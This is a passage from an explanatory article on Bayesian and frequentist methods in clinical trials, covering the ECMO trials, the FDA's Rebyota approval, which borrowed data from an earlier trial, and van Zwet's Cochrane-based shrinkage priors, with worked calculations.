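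An exact analysis that ignored the design came close to significance at the 1% level, and Lin and Wei warned that this exaggerates the evidence. A believer in the likelihood principle would say that the analysis merely uses the data that occurred. Begg's approach of fixing the totals could not be repeated either. Once the group sizes and the total number of survivors are fixed, the Harvard design allows only one possible result, so the p-value would be 1 however well ECMO worked.

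The statistician Richard Royall pointed out that the Harvard team could have applied Ware's prior to the Michigan trial before starting their own. Combining the first version of the prior with data from the ten infants randomised in Michigan gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for ECMO being better, equal or worse. These are practically the same as the probabilities after the Harvard trial's first phase. Royall concluded that the Harvard trial should never have begun, while Begg thought that it should have continued to randomise after the nineteenth infant.

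Ware accepted Royall's arithmetic, but did not think such scanty evidence should determine the treatment of hundreds or thousands of future infants. This seems inconsistent, since he had used the same posterior to justify ending randomisation, but it can be defended. A probability of 0.90 that ECMO was better does not show how much better it was, and doctors must weigh the size of the benefit against the danger of brain damage. That size was still almost unknown, because with a uniform prior, the Michigan control leaves the risk of death on conventional treatment anywhere between 16% and 99%.

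### The British trial

The two American trials did not settle the matter in Britain. Macrae and Field (2016) recall in *Our study 20 years on* that the trials' poor quality held back the spread of ECMO outside the United States. Between 1993 and 1995, the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group randomised 185 infants from 55 hospitals (*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, 1996). Half were to go to a specialist centre that could provide ECMO, and the rest stayed where they were for conventional care.

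In the ECMO group, 30 of 93 infants died (32%), compared with 54 of 92 in the other group (59%). The risk ratio was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.77 and p = 0.0005. The organisers stopped recruitment early because the advantage of ECMO was so clear. The p-value is small enough that a frequentist could adjust for the interim analyses and still find the result significant.

The priors that disagreed so widely about Michigan now agree about the direction of the effect:

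| Trial | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on conventional treatment | Any benefit, sceptical prior | Any benefit, uniform priors | Risk halved, uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harvard, randomised infants | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| UK | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.27 |

Each row applies the prior to that trial's data alone. Under uniform priors, the probability of halving is highest in the smallest trial and falls as the number of infants grows. Michigan's 0.96 was calculated correctly, but it depended on the untested assumption that uniform priors described these risks reasonably well. The UK trial had enough deaths in both groups to estimate the risks without relying on that assumption.

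The three trials measured slightly different things. The UK figures include the 16% of infants in the ECMO group who never received it, so they show the effect of a policy of referral, and ECMO itself may do more for those who get it. But the death rate on conventional treatment was well below the 80% to 90% that the Michigan doctors had assumed, so more infants would have to survive on ECMO just to match conventional treatment. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in a follow-up report with the same title, found that the better survival was not offset by poor outcomes at age four.

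Whether ECMO "halves deaths" in the UK trial still depends on whether we compare odds or risks. With a flat prior on the log odds ratio, the probability that ECMO at least halves the *odds* of death is 0.90, compared with 0.27 for at least halving the risk. The estimated odds ratio is 0.34 and the risk ratio is 0.55. They differ this much because deaths were common, as in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK.

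## Rebyota: an approval that rested on a posterior probability

In November 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, after a trial whose main analysis combined the new results with those of an earlier trial. Combining data this way helps when a company cannot recruit enough patients for another trial. The combined analysis gave a probability of 0.991 that Rebyota is better than placebo. A conventional analysis of the new trial alone gave p = 0.15.

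Rebyota is a suspension of bacteria from donated human stool, given as an enema and meant to prevent the return of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Antibiotics clear the infection, but it often comes back. After three episodes, the recurrence rate is 65%, according to the FDA's (2022) briefing document for its advisers. The trials counted a treatment as successful if the infection did not return within eight weeks. "Halving" here means halving the risk of recurrence.

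### One trial in place of two

The developer, Rebiotix, first planned two placebo-controlled trials of about 300 patients each. But in 2013 the FDA had begun to tolerate unapproved stool transplants for infections that standard treatment had not cured. Patients who could get a transplant elsewhere had less reason to risk getting a placebo, and recruitment was slow. The FDA and Rebiotix agreed on a single trial that would borrow data from a smaller trial completed in 2015.

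They also set two thresholds for the posterior probability that Rebyota beats placebo. A probability above 0.9993 would count as much as two successful trials, and one above 0.975 would count as one. These are the results, using the patient groups on which the FDA based its main analysis:

| | Success on Rebyota | Success on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial, one dose | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |
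| New trial | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Bayesian model combining them | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

The 95% credible interval for the combined difference was 2.3 to 24.0 points. The trial paper, *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (2022), reports the same success rates and probability of 0.991, which exceeded the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Rebiotix's planned analysis gave a posterior probability of 0.986. It borrowed preliminary data that mistakenly omitted six patients, and the two trials defined their patient groups differently. During its review, the FDA asked for matching definitions, and the revised analysis gave 0.991. The change came after the results were known, but both probabilities fall between the two thresholds.

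Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety Fecal Microbiota, Live (RBX2660)*, also calculated a probability of 0.93 that the benefit exceeds 5 percentage points and 0.72 that it exceeds 10. The model's recurrence rates are 29.4% on Rebyota and 42.5% on placebo, a risk ratio of 0.69. The published intervals imply a probability of only about 0.02 that Rebyota at least halves the risk of recurrence, meaning a true ratio of 0.5 or less.

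### The new trial alone

Without the earlier trial, the arithmetic is the same as for GUSTO:

difference = 71.19 − 62.35 = 8.83 points

standard error = √(0.712 × 0.288/177 + 0.624 × 0.376/85) = 0.0626, or 6.26 points

95% confidence interval = 8.83 ± 1.96 × 6.26 = −3.4 to 21.1 points

Rebiotix's *RBX2660 Sponsor Briefing Document* (2022) gives this interval, with p = 0.15. The estimate lies 1.41 standard errors above zero, so a reader with a flat prior would put the probability of any benefit at 0.92. That falls short of both thresholds, so Rebyota needed the borrowed data to pass.

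### How the earlier trial becomes a prior

The simplest way to borrow from the earlier trial is to use its result as the prior and update it with the new trial's result. For the success rate on placebo, the prior would be centred on 44.2%, with a standard deviation equal to the earlier trial's standard error, 7.6 percentage points. This treats the earlier patients as if they had been in the new trial. The weighted-average formula gives the earlier trial 33% of the weight.

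But the true placebo rates may differ, because the patients or their care differed. Write τ for the standard deviation of that difference. The prior for the new trial's rate becomes wider:

prior variance = 7.6² + τ²

If τ is 20 points, the earlier trial's share of the weight drops from 33% to 6%. The weight depends on τ, which nobody knows. In *dynamic borrowing*, the analysts give τ its own prior and update it with the data. If the two trials' results are far apart, large values of τ become more probable and the earlier trial gets less weight.

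A stripped-down version shows the effect. Suppose that before the new trial there is an even chance that τ is zero and that it is 20 points. For different gaps between the two observed placebo rates, Bayes's theorem gives:

| Gap between the observed placebo rates | Probability that τ is zero | Average weight on the earlier trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.68 | 24% |
| 18 points (the actual gap) | 0.33 | 14% |
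| 30 points | 0.03 | 6% |

Rebyota's analysts used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which allows a continuous range of differences between trials instead of just two. This model also gives the earlier trial more weight when its results resemble the new ones, as Rebiotix explains. The protection is limited when there is only one earlier trial, because a single comparison provides little information about how much such trials usually differ. The weight therefore still depends a good deal on the prior for τ.

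The FDA accepted the borrowing because it considered the trials "generally exchangeable". Trials are exchangeable if they can be treated as a representative sample from a larger population of similar trials. Both trials were randomised and blinded, and they tested the same product.

### Where the extra four points came from

Borrowing data from the earlier trial raised the estimated benefit from 8.8 to 13.1 percentage points. The increase came from the placebo group, whose estimated success rate fell from 62.4% to 57.5%, while the rate for Rebyota fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.6%. Adding about 31 of the earlier trial's 43 placebo patients to the new trial would have lowered the placebo rate by the same amount.

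The earlier trial's patients were probably harder to treat. They needed at least two recurrences to enter, unless they had been hospitalized with severe infections, while the new trial required only one. In the two groups that supplied the borrowed data, 43% and 57% of patients had been hospitalized for the infection, compared with 13% and 12% in the new trial. One would expect such patients to have a lower success rate on placebo, so their lower rate does not suggest that the new trial's placebo group was merely lucky.

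The new Rebyota trial gave Rebyota to twice as many patients as it gave placebo. If we add the two trials together, the earlier patients make up 34% of the placebo total but only 18% of the Rebyota total, so their poorer outlook lowers placebo's results more than Rebyota's. Brophy and Joseph's pooling of the t-PA trials had a similar problem.

Comparing the groups within each trial before combining the differences avoids this:

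| Weight on the earlier trial | Combined difference | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 points | 0.92 |
| Half | 10.4 points | 0.964 |
| Full | 11.6 points | 0.984 |

Even with the earlier trial at full weight, the combined difference is smaller than the model's 13.1 points. The probability of benefit passes 0.975 only if the earlier trial keeps nearly three quarters of its weight or more. Under the sceptical prior from the GREAT analysis, it reaches only 0.96 even with both trials at full weight. Rebyota probably works on any of these calculations, but whether it passed the threshold depended on how the analysts borrowed from the earlier trial.

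### Why missing the higher threshold was not fatal

Wang (2022), in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, gives the FDA's reasons for approval. The agency had decided beforehand that meeting the higher threshold would be enough to demonstrate effectiveness. The result met only the lower one, so the reviewers also considered the seriousness of the disease, the shortage of treatments, the difficulty of recruiting, and the similar success rates in other studies of Rebyota and of stool transplants.

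The last of these is weak evidence. In one study without a placebo group, treatment succeeded in 78.9% of patients on Rebyota, compared with 30.7% of earlier patients who had received antibiotics. But in the new trial, treatment also succeeded in 62.4% of patients on placebo. A high success rate on Rebyota therefore shows little by itself, and a comparison with past patients can greatly exaggerate the benefit, as happened with the Harvard records for ECMO.

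The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. Some doubted the statistical robustness of the credible interval because the trial was small, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022). Others found the results persuasive enough given how ill the patients were and how hard it was to recruit them. The posterior probability was therefore not the only consideration, but without it Rebiotix would have had only two placebo-controlled trials, neither with a statistically significant main result.

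### The 2026 draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 gives general advice on arrangements like this one, in which a Bayesian analysis provides a trial's main result. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that companies can define success as a high enough posterior probability that the effect exceeds a threshold, which can be zero or the smallest effect that matters to patients. Under the second kind of rule, GUSTO would have failed to show a gain of one percentage point.

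Companies must choose and justify the prior before the trial starts and show how much it influences the result. According to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the guidance, companies that borrow outside data should consider its quality and relevance, the design of the studies that produced it, and whether individual patient records are available. Those records would help with a problem like Rebyota's, because analysts could compare patients with similar histories.

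The guidance also covers prior-data conflict, where the new results disagree with the prior. Ji reports that it recommends safeguards such as giving the outside data less weight and repeating the analysis under other assumptions. Rebyota's 18-point gap in placebo rates is a mild example. The gap is 2.0 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in 20.

Small populations are the main reason to accept these complications. The FDA press release describes Bayesian methods as especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there may never be enough patients for a large trial. A company testing a treatment in children might borrow information from trials in adults. That information could then outweigh the data from a small trial, as the cardiologist's prior did in GREAT.

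The FDA issued the document for public comment and lists it as a draft, so its recommendations may still change.

### A Bayesian rule with a frequentist guarantee

Under the draft guidance, a company can choose its posterior threshold so that the type I error rate stays low. Analysts simulate many trials of a useless treatment, count how often the posterior probability passes the threshold, and raise the threshold until this happens in, say, only 2.5% of trials. Like Pfizer's vaccine trial, this combines Bayesian and frequentist methods.

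The guarantee costs little when the prior is weak. Borrowing is different, as Rebyota's own numbers show. Take the difference in success rates as the only unknown, treat its estimate as normally distributed, and give the earlier trial full weight. Write *x* for the difference in the new trial, in percentage points:

precision of the new trial = 1/6.26² = 0.0255

precision of the earlier trial = 1/10.79² = 0.0086

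posterior mean = (0.0255 × *x* + 0.0086 × 19.9) / 0.0341

posterior standard deviation = √(1/0.0341) = 5.4 points

The probability of benefit exceeds 0.975 when the posterior mean is more than 1.96 posterior standard deviations above zero. Solving for *x* gives a cutoff of 7.5 points. Without borrowing, the cutoff is 1.96 × 6.26 = 12.3 points. The lower cutoff makes it easier to approve an effective treatment, and also a useless one:

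| Rule for approval | Cutoff in the new trial | Useless treatments approved | Treatments with a 10-point benefit approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing, probability above 0.975 | 12.3 points | 2.5% | 36% |
| Full borrowing, probability above 0.975 | 7.5 points | 12% | 66% |
| Full borrowing, probability above 0.9956 | 12.3 points | 2.5% | 36% |

The third rule restores the guarantee by raising the threshold. It makes the same decisions as the first rule because the earlier results are fixed when the new trial begins, so the prior can only move the cutoff, and only one cutoff gives a 2.5% error rate. A frequentist who wanted the 66% could get it without a prior by testing the new trial at the 12% level.

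Dynamic borrowing is subject to the same limit. In this simplified setting, a single cutoff is the rule that detects real benefits most often for a given error rate. If dynamic borrowing also amounts to a cutoff, strict error control again sets that cutoff at 12.3 points. A more complicated rule would detect real benefits less often.

Borrowing can still help somewhat if a regulator accepts a less strict guarantee, such as a low error rate only for placebo rates close to those in earlier trials. A company could then put fewer patients on placebo and make up the difference with placebo patients from earlier trials. But if the true placebo rate falls outside the expected range, the error rate can rise well above the stated one.

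Rebyota's thresholds did not strictly control the type I error rate either. Rebiotix described the 0.975 threshold as holding that rate at 2.5%. But Adewuni and Gao specify that the thresholds matched their error rates "without borrowing", and the actual analysis did borrow. Because the earlier result was favourable, a useless treatment had a more than 2.5% chance of passing. The simplified calculation gives about 12%, although the real model would give a somewhat different figure.

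A frequentist can defend this by counting both trials as one research programme. If Rebyota were useless and both trials were repeated from the start, a test that combined them at full weight would succeed 2.5% of the time. The 12% applies only to the rare programmes whose first trial looked as good as this one. But this defence works only if the company committed to combining the trials before results from either were available. Rebiotix added the borrowing after preliminary results from the earlier trial were available. If companies borrow only from encouraging trials, a useless treatment gets extra chances to pass.

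### Two meanings of a mistaken approval

Regulators have a good reason to want an error rate that holds whatever the truth is. The companies whose products they judge profit from approval, choose which earlier trials to propose as priors, and know those trials better than anyone else. A strict type I error rate limits how often a useless product can succeed, even if the company's prior is far too optimistic. This limit also doesn't depend on what share of tested products are useless, which the regulator may not know.

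In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University who also advises the FDA, argues that the type I error rate is the wrong error rate to control. It is the chance of a positive result when the drug has no effect. Someone deciding whether to approve a drug already has the positive result and needs to know the chance that the drug doesn't work despite it. For Rebyota, the posterior probability of 0.991 puts that chance at 0.9%.

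The two errors require different simulations. For the type I error rate, analysts simulate 1,000 trials of a treatment with no effect and count the positive results. For the other, Harrell would simulate 1,000 trials, each with a true effect drawn from a prior, keep only the positive trials, and count how many of those treatments work.

We can compare the approval rules above on both measures. Imagine 1,000 treatments whose earlier trials all came out exactly like Rebyota's, and assume that each treatment either does nothing or raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. An earlier result like Rebyota's is about 3.6 times as probable if the treatment works as if it does nothing. Of these 1,000 treatments, 783 work if half of all treatments do, and 286 work if only one in ten does.

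| Treatments that work, before any trial | Rule for approval | Useless ones approved | Effective ones approved | Approvals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | New trial alone | 5 of 217 | 281 of 783 | 2% |
| 50% | Full borrowing | 25 of 217 | 514 of 783 | 5% |
| 10% | New trial alone | 18 of 714 | 102 of 286 | 15% |
| 10% | Full borrowing | 83 of 714 | 188 of 286 | 31% |

The type I error rate of each rule, 2.5% or 12%, is the same in both halves of the table. Regulators value that stability, but it also means they cannot use the rate to work out what share of their approvals are mistaken. With the new trial alone, that share is 2% in one half and 15% in the other. Harrell is right that it matters more than the type I error rate to someone who has to act on a positive result.

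In the table, if half of all treatments work, borrowing leads to 233 additional effective treatments and 20 additional useless ones, which is a good trade-off for a serious disease with few alternatives. If one in ten works, borrowing leads to 86 additional effective treatments and 65 additional useless ones, and the case for it is much weaker.

Harrell's measure is only as reliable as the prior, though. Both rules require a posterior probability above 0.975, so no more than 2.5% of approvals should be mistaken. In the table, up to 31% are mistaken, because the calculation started from a flat prior, which does not allow for a large group of treatments that do nothing. Harrell acknowledges the general point that the error probabilities are right by definition only if the analyst and the reviewer share a prior, and he suggests simulating what happens when they do not.

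As with GREAT, the two sides also disagree about looking at the data early. Rebyota's trial had two interim analyses, and the statisticians raised the higher threshold from 0.99875 to 0.9993 to allow for them. Harrell considers such adjustments unnecessary because a later posterior replaces an earlier one. In his simulations, a conventional design with these adjustments needed more than twice as many patients on average to reach a decision, which is a serious drawback for a disease with too few willing patients. A regulator can reply that using fewer patients depends on trusting the prior, since a posterior based on an over-optimistic prior will pass the threshold too early and too often.

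The draft guidance lets companies either keep the type I error rate low or, if the FDA agrees, design the trial around Bayesian measures such as the probability of a correct decision. Ji thinks the effects of tying a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate are still unclear and need more study. The arithmetic above shows one of these effects when Bayesian methods are used to borrow from an earlier trial. Under strict control of the type I error rate, the earlier trial can change the reported probability but not the decision. Under the Bayesian alternative it can change both, and the FDA then has to judge whether the prior realistically reflects how often such treatments work.

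## The Cochrane trials: thousands of past results as the prior

The share of approvals that are mistaken depends on how often the treatments under test work, and usually someone has to guess that rate. In the biostatistician Richard Simon's calculation, mentioned with GREAT, 36% of significant results are false if 10% of treatments work. The figure would be 6% if half of all treatments worked and 86% if one in 100 did.

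Simon's calculation also sorts treatments into those that work well and those that do nothing, although real effects vary in size. Tens of thousands of trials have reported results, so statisticians can try to estimate the whole range of effects instead of guessing a single percentage. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2021) does this with 23,551 randomised trials from the database of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.

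### Removing the noise

For each trial, van Zwet and his co-authors took the main result for efficacy and divided the estimate by its standard error. Call this the observed ratio. GREAT's was −2.03, and a ratio of 1.96 in either direction gives p = 0.05. The true ratio is the true effect divided by the same standard error. Nobody can observe it, but the two are related in a simple way:

observed ratio = true ratio + noise

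The noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, because dividing by the standard error puts every trial on that scale. It is also independent of the true ratio, so across many trials the variances add:

variance of observed ratios = variance of true ratios + 1

No single normal distribution fitted the observed ratios, because many were near zero and a few were very large. A mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero and weighted in different proportions, fitted them well. Subtracting 1 from the variance of each gave the distribution of the true ratios. For example, a standard deviation of 2.38 for the observed ratios became √(2.38² − 1) = 2.16 for the true ones.

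| Share of trials | Standard deviation, observed ratios | Standard deviation, true ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

The four rows describe a curve and need not correspond to four kinds of treatment. The curve is symmetrical because van Zwet and his co-authors ignored the direction of each result. They did so because the database does not record whether a higher number is good or bad for patients, and because they wanted to treat both groups in a trial alike.

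The distribution of true ratios shows how much power trials have, meaning the probability that a trial reaches significance given the size of the true effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power, and 90% requires a true ratio of about 3.2. The median true ratio in the Cochrane trials, ignoring direction, was 0.83, which gives a power of 13%. The average power was 28%, and only about 12% of trials reached 80%.

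Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) report in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* that only 29% of the Cochrane trials had p-values of 0.05 or less. If every trial had had 80% power, about 80% would have. Researchers planned their trials to detect effects worth having, and most treatments turned out to have smaller ones, so the shortfall does not mean that they calculated their sample sizes wrongly.

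### A result with p = 0.05

Suppose a new trial reports an odds ratio for death of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.00. On the log scale, the estimate is −0.357 and the standard error is 0.182, so the observed ratio of estimate to standard error is −1.96 and p = 0.05. The distribution of true ratios across the Cochrane trials can serve as the prior.

Bayes's theorem first changes the shares of the four normal distributions, according to how well each predicts an observed ratio of this size. Within each one, the weighted average used for GREAT applies. The prior mean is zero and the noise has a variance of 1, so the estimate is multiplied by *v*/(*v* + 1), where *v* is the variance of the true ratios:

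| Standard deviation, true ratios | Share before | Share after | Estimate multiplied by | Probability that the direction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5.64 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average, using the shares after | | | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The posterior mean is −0.357 × 0.63 = −0.226, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.80. The reported 30% cut in the odds of death becomes 20%. Statisticians call this pull towards zero "shrinkage". The 95% credible interval runs from 0.56 to 1.07, and the probability that the treatment at least halves the odds is 0.004, compared with 0.03 under a flat prior.

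Shrinkage is weaker when the evidence is stronger. The multiplier is 0.55 for an observed ratio of 1 and 0.74 for a ratio of 3. Pfizer's vaccine trial had an absolute ratio of about 8.3, which gives a multiplier of 0.96. Its estimated efficacy would fall only from 95.0% to about 94.4%, whereas the sceptical prior from the GREAT analysis lowered it to 84%. The Cochrane prior shrinks the estimate less because it allows for the occasional very large effect.

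Results that are just significant usually overstate the true effect, which is often called the winner's curse. According to van Zwet and colleagues, the median such estimate is 1.7 times as large as the true effect, and a quarter of results with p between 0.01 and 0.05 overstate it by a factor of at least 2.8. They also found exaggeration in results that fall short of significance, with a median factor of 1.74 for p-values between 0.05 and 0.10.

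The 2021 paper reanalyses ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, which falls in that range. The hazard ratio shrinks towards 1, from 0.75 to 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.07. The probability that the capillary refill strategy reduces mortality is 91%, compared with 92% under Spiegelhalter's sceptical prior.

Exaggeration also makes significant results hard to repeat. After a trial with p = 0.05, a second trial of the same size would have only a 29% chance of a significant result in the same direction. Even after a trial with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.005, the chance is only 58%. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the original finding was a fluke.

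### Coverage among significant results

The 95% confidence intervals of these trials contain the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should. But among significant results the figure is 89%, and among the rest it is 97%. Weighted by how common each kind of result is, they average out correctly:

0.29 × 0.89 + 0.71 × 0.97 = 0.95

Neyman's guarantee applies only to all the results together. The split between the two groups depends on the true effect, as the normal distribution shows:

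| True ratio | Power | Coverage, significant results | Coverage, other results | Coverage, all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.83 (Cochrane median) | 13% | 79% | 97% | 95% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 97% | 88% | 95% |

When the true effect is small, an estimate reaches significance only if random error exaggerates it, and the larger that error, the more likely the interval is to miss the true effect. Most estimates of a large true effect are significant, and the rest fall short because random error made them too small.

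When p is exactly 0.05, the coverage is 92%. One end of the 95% interval then lies at no effect, so the interval misses the true effect mainly when that effect is in the opposite direction to the estimate, which has a probability of 7%.

Lee's method would leave the forecast for a significant interval at 95%, but someone who knows how true effects are distributed across trials can make a better forecast.

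The shortfall is larger for a reader who wants to know a treatment's average effect across similar trials, since patients and methods differ between them. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, used 1,635 sets of trials, each about one treatment, to estimate how much effects vary between trials. In a simulated copy of the database, the usual 95% interval contained the average effect 82% of the time, but only 63% when the result was statistically significant.

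### What happened to the 36%?

In Simon's calculation, 36% of significant results are false, while in the Cochrane analysis only 2% point in the wrong direction. The figures differ mostly because the two analyses define a mistake differently. Simon counts every significant result for a treatment with no effect as a mistake. The Cochrane prior contains no treatments with exactly no effect, so a significant result in favour of a drug counts as correct even if the drug lowers the odds of death by only 0.1%.

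In the invented trial with the odds ratio of 0.70, the probability that the true effect is less than about a quarter of the estimate, including the possibility of harm, is 0.22. So although there is a 93% chance that the treatment cuts the odds of death, there is about a one in five chance that it cuts them by less than 9% or raises them.

More trials would hardly help to separate useless treatments from nearly useless ones, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes true ratios of 0 and 0.1 hard to tell apart. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, note that if some effects were exactly zero, most of their estimates would barely change, but the meaning of "the right direction" would. The data therefore don't resolve Wagenmakers and Gronau's disagreement with Spiegelhalter over effects of exactly zero. They do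 show that small effects are common, which both sides already believed.

### Probabilities that are also frequencies

A frequentist can accept the posterior probability of 0.93 as a frequency across trials. If we drew trials at random from the Cochrane database and kept those with p = 0.05, the estimate would have the correct sign in about 93% of them. Neyman doubted that true effects are random or have a known distribution. Here, drawing the trial at random makes its true effect random, and we can estimate the distribution from thousands of other results. Van Zwet and colleagues suggest that non-Bayesians regard this distribution as simply a model of how true effects vary across trials.

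The method also does well by frequentist standards. In van Zwet and colleagues' simulated database, Bayesian estimates of each trial's effect were as accurate as the usual estimates would have been with 71% more patients. The Bayesian 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, both overall and among significant results. A simulation built from the fitted distribution was likely to favour the method, so van Zwet and colleagues also checked estimates of the average effect against other real trials of the same treatments. The gain in accuracy was about as large as the simulation had predicted.

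These are averages over many treatments. For treatments with large true effects, the usual estimate does better, because shrinkage moves the estimate away from the true effect. A company with an exceptional drug could fairly object that the Cochrane prior lowers its estimate because other treatments failed, but it would have to show that its drug is exceptional.

In the heading of a blog post about this research, *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), Gelman calls it "kind of irresponsible" to ignore all those earlier trials. In *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), he recommends priors centred on zero, which represent a world in which most effects are small, as the default for clinical trials, rather than sceptical priors centred on harm.

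In *How not to turn power on its head* (2026), Mayo criticises an assumption that readers might draw from the low power of most trials, namely that a significant result is good evidence only for effects that the trial had a good chance of detecting. The invented trial shows why she objects. Its power was 13% if the true signal-to-noise ratio was 0.83, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.86. Yet the claim that the treatment does better than that has a severity of 0.87, because a treatment no better than that would usually have produced a weaker result. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.60, but the claim that the treatment does better than that has a severity of only 0.20.

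Mayo is right about this, and the Cochrane calculation does not make the mistake. It lowers the probability of the first claim to 0.64 because small effects are common among trials, and it does not rely on an argument about power. The disagreement is about whether the frequency of small effects in other trials belongs in the assessment of this one. A severity assessment leaves it out because the trials of other companies' failed drugs did not test this drug.

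### Which trials are like this one?

To apply the 93% to a particular trial, a reader has to regard it as a typical member of the collection. Statisticians call the chosen collection a reference class, and a trial always belongs to several. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), by van Zwet and Gelman, used a narrower one, with 178 Cochrane studies of efficacy against placebo labelled "phase 3". These are the large trials that companies usually run before seeking approval, after smaller trials have weeded out many failures. The true effects were larger relative to the noise:

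| Reference class | Estimate multiplied by, at p = 0.05 | Odds ratio of 0.70 becomes | Wrong direction | Probability that GREAT's treatment halves the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,551 Cochrane trials | 0.63 | 0.80 | 7% | 0.25 |
| 178 phase 3 placebo trials | 0.87 | 0.73 | 3% | 0.43 |

For GREAT, both figures lie between the 0.09 from the sceptical prior and the 0.55 from the flat one. GREAT's doctors used placebos, but they were comparing earlier with later treatment, so a reader could defend either class. The narrower class resembles a new drug's final trial more closely, but its 178 trials give a much rougher estimate of the distribution. Restricting the class further, to trials of one drug for one disease, would often leave only two or three, and the analyst would again face the problem of borrowing from an earlier trial, as with Rebyota.

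Anyone can inspect the collection and repeat the calculation, so this choice of prior is easier to argue about than a cardiologist's opinion, but it is still a judgement. *From P Values to Objective Probabilities* also replaces expert opinion with a sample of Cochrane results, but it leaves out reviews of new drugs, and nothing in the data shows that this exclusion is right.

### Trials that nobody published

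The calculation also assumes that the collection is complete, or at least that its gaps are unrelated to the results. Cochrane's reviewers look for unpublished trials, but they can't find them all. If disappointing trials are missing, true effects are smaller than the fitted distribution implies. Van Zwet and colleagues accept that power is then probably even lower and exaggeration greater.

Chen, Guan and colleagues tried to correct for this, using 326,060 results from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. Very few of the observed ratios lie between −1.96 and 1.96, which is clear evidence of selection. They discarded every ratio below 2.1 in absolute value and assumed that, above that point, a result's chance of appearing does not depend on its size. They then used the shape of the remaining distribution to estimate what was missing. They calculated that a significant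 result was roughly 11 to 21 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of a programme to prevent infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The hazard ratio was 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.96, and the log hazard ratio divided by its standard error had an absolute value of 2.22. Using the abstracts as the prior, after correction for selection, shrinks this value to between 1.39 and 1.49, and using the Cochrane distribution shrinks it to 1.46. Both priors give a hazard ratio of about 0.80, and this agreement is reassuring because the two collections are so different.

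They also applied the correction to the Cochrane trials. They estimate that 10% to 11% of trials have at least 80% power without the correction, and 7% to 13% with it. Those figures assume a mixture of normal distributions like the one in the 2021 paper. If the distribution can have any shape, the corrected range widens to between 2% and 25%. Under any of these assumptions, most trials have less than 80% power. The correction would fail if researchers calculated twenty results and reported only the largest.

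### The particular drug, and the size of its trial

The Cochrane prior leaves out everything known about the treatment. For the GREAT trial, it gives harm from earlier treatment the same probability as benefit, whereas the cardiologist thought harm very unlikely. Van Zwet and colleagues say that treating a trial as a random draw ignores its distinguishing features, and that someone has to assess whether those features should change the answer. They also want researchers to keep reporting the usual estimate and standard error for each trial so that others can combine the results later.

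A less obvious problem comes from measuring effects in standard errors. Consider a tiny trial with an odds ratio of 0.20 and a huge one with an odds ratio of 0.90, both with p = 0.05. Their observed ratios are equal, so the method multiplies both estimates by 0.63:

tiny trial: 0.20 becomes 0.36

huge trial: 0.90 becomes 0.94

A 64% cut in the odds of death is still hard to believe for most treatments. The prior allows for such a cut because a true ratio of 1, for example, means a large effect in a small trial and a small effect in a large one. Before any data, the prior gives GREAT's treatment an 11% chance of halving the odds of death. If the doctors had enrolled four times as many patients, it would have given the same treatment a 3% chance.

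To a strict Bayesian this is absurd, since enrolling more patients does not make a drug weaker. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that researchers choose a trial's size to detect the effect they consider plausible or important, so a small trial can be a sign that they expected a large effect. But some trials are small because money ran out or the disease is rare, as with Rebyota and ECMO, and then the size is weak evidence about the effect.

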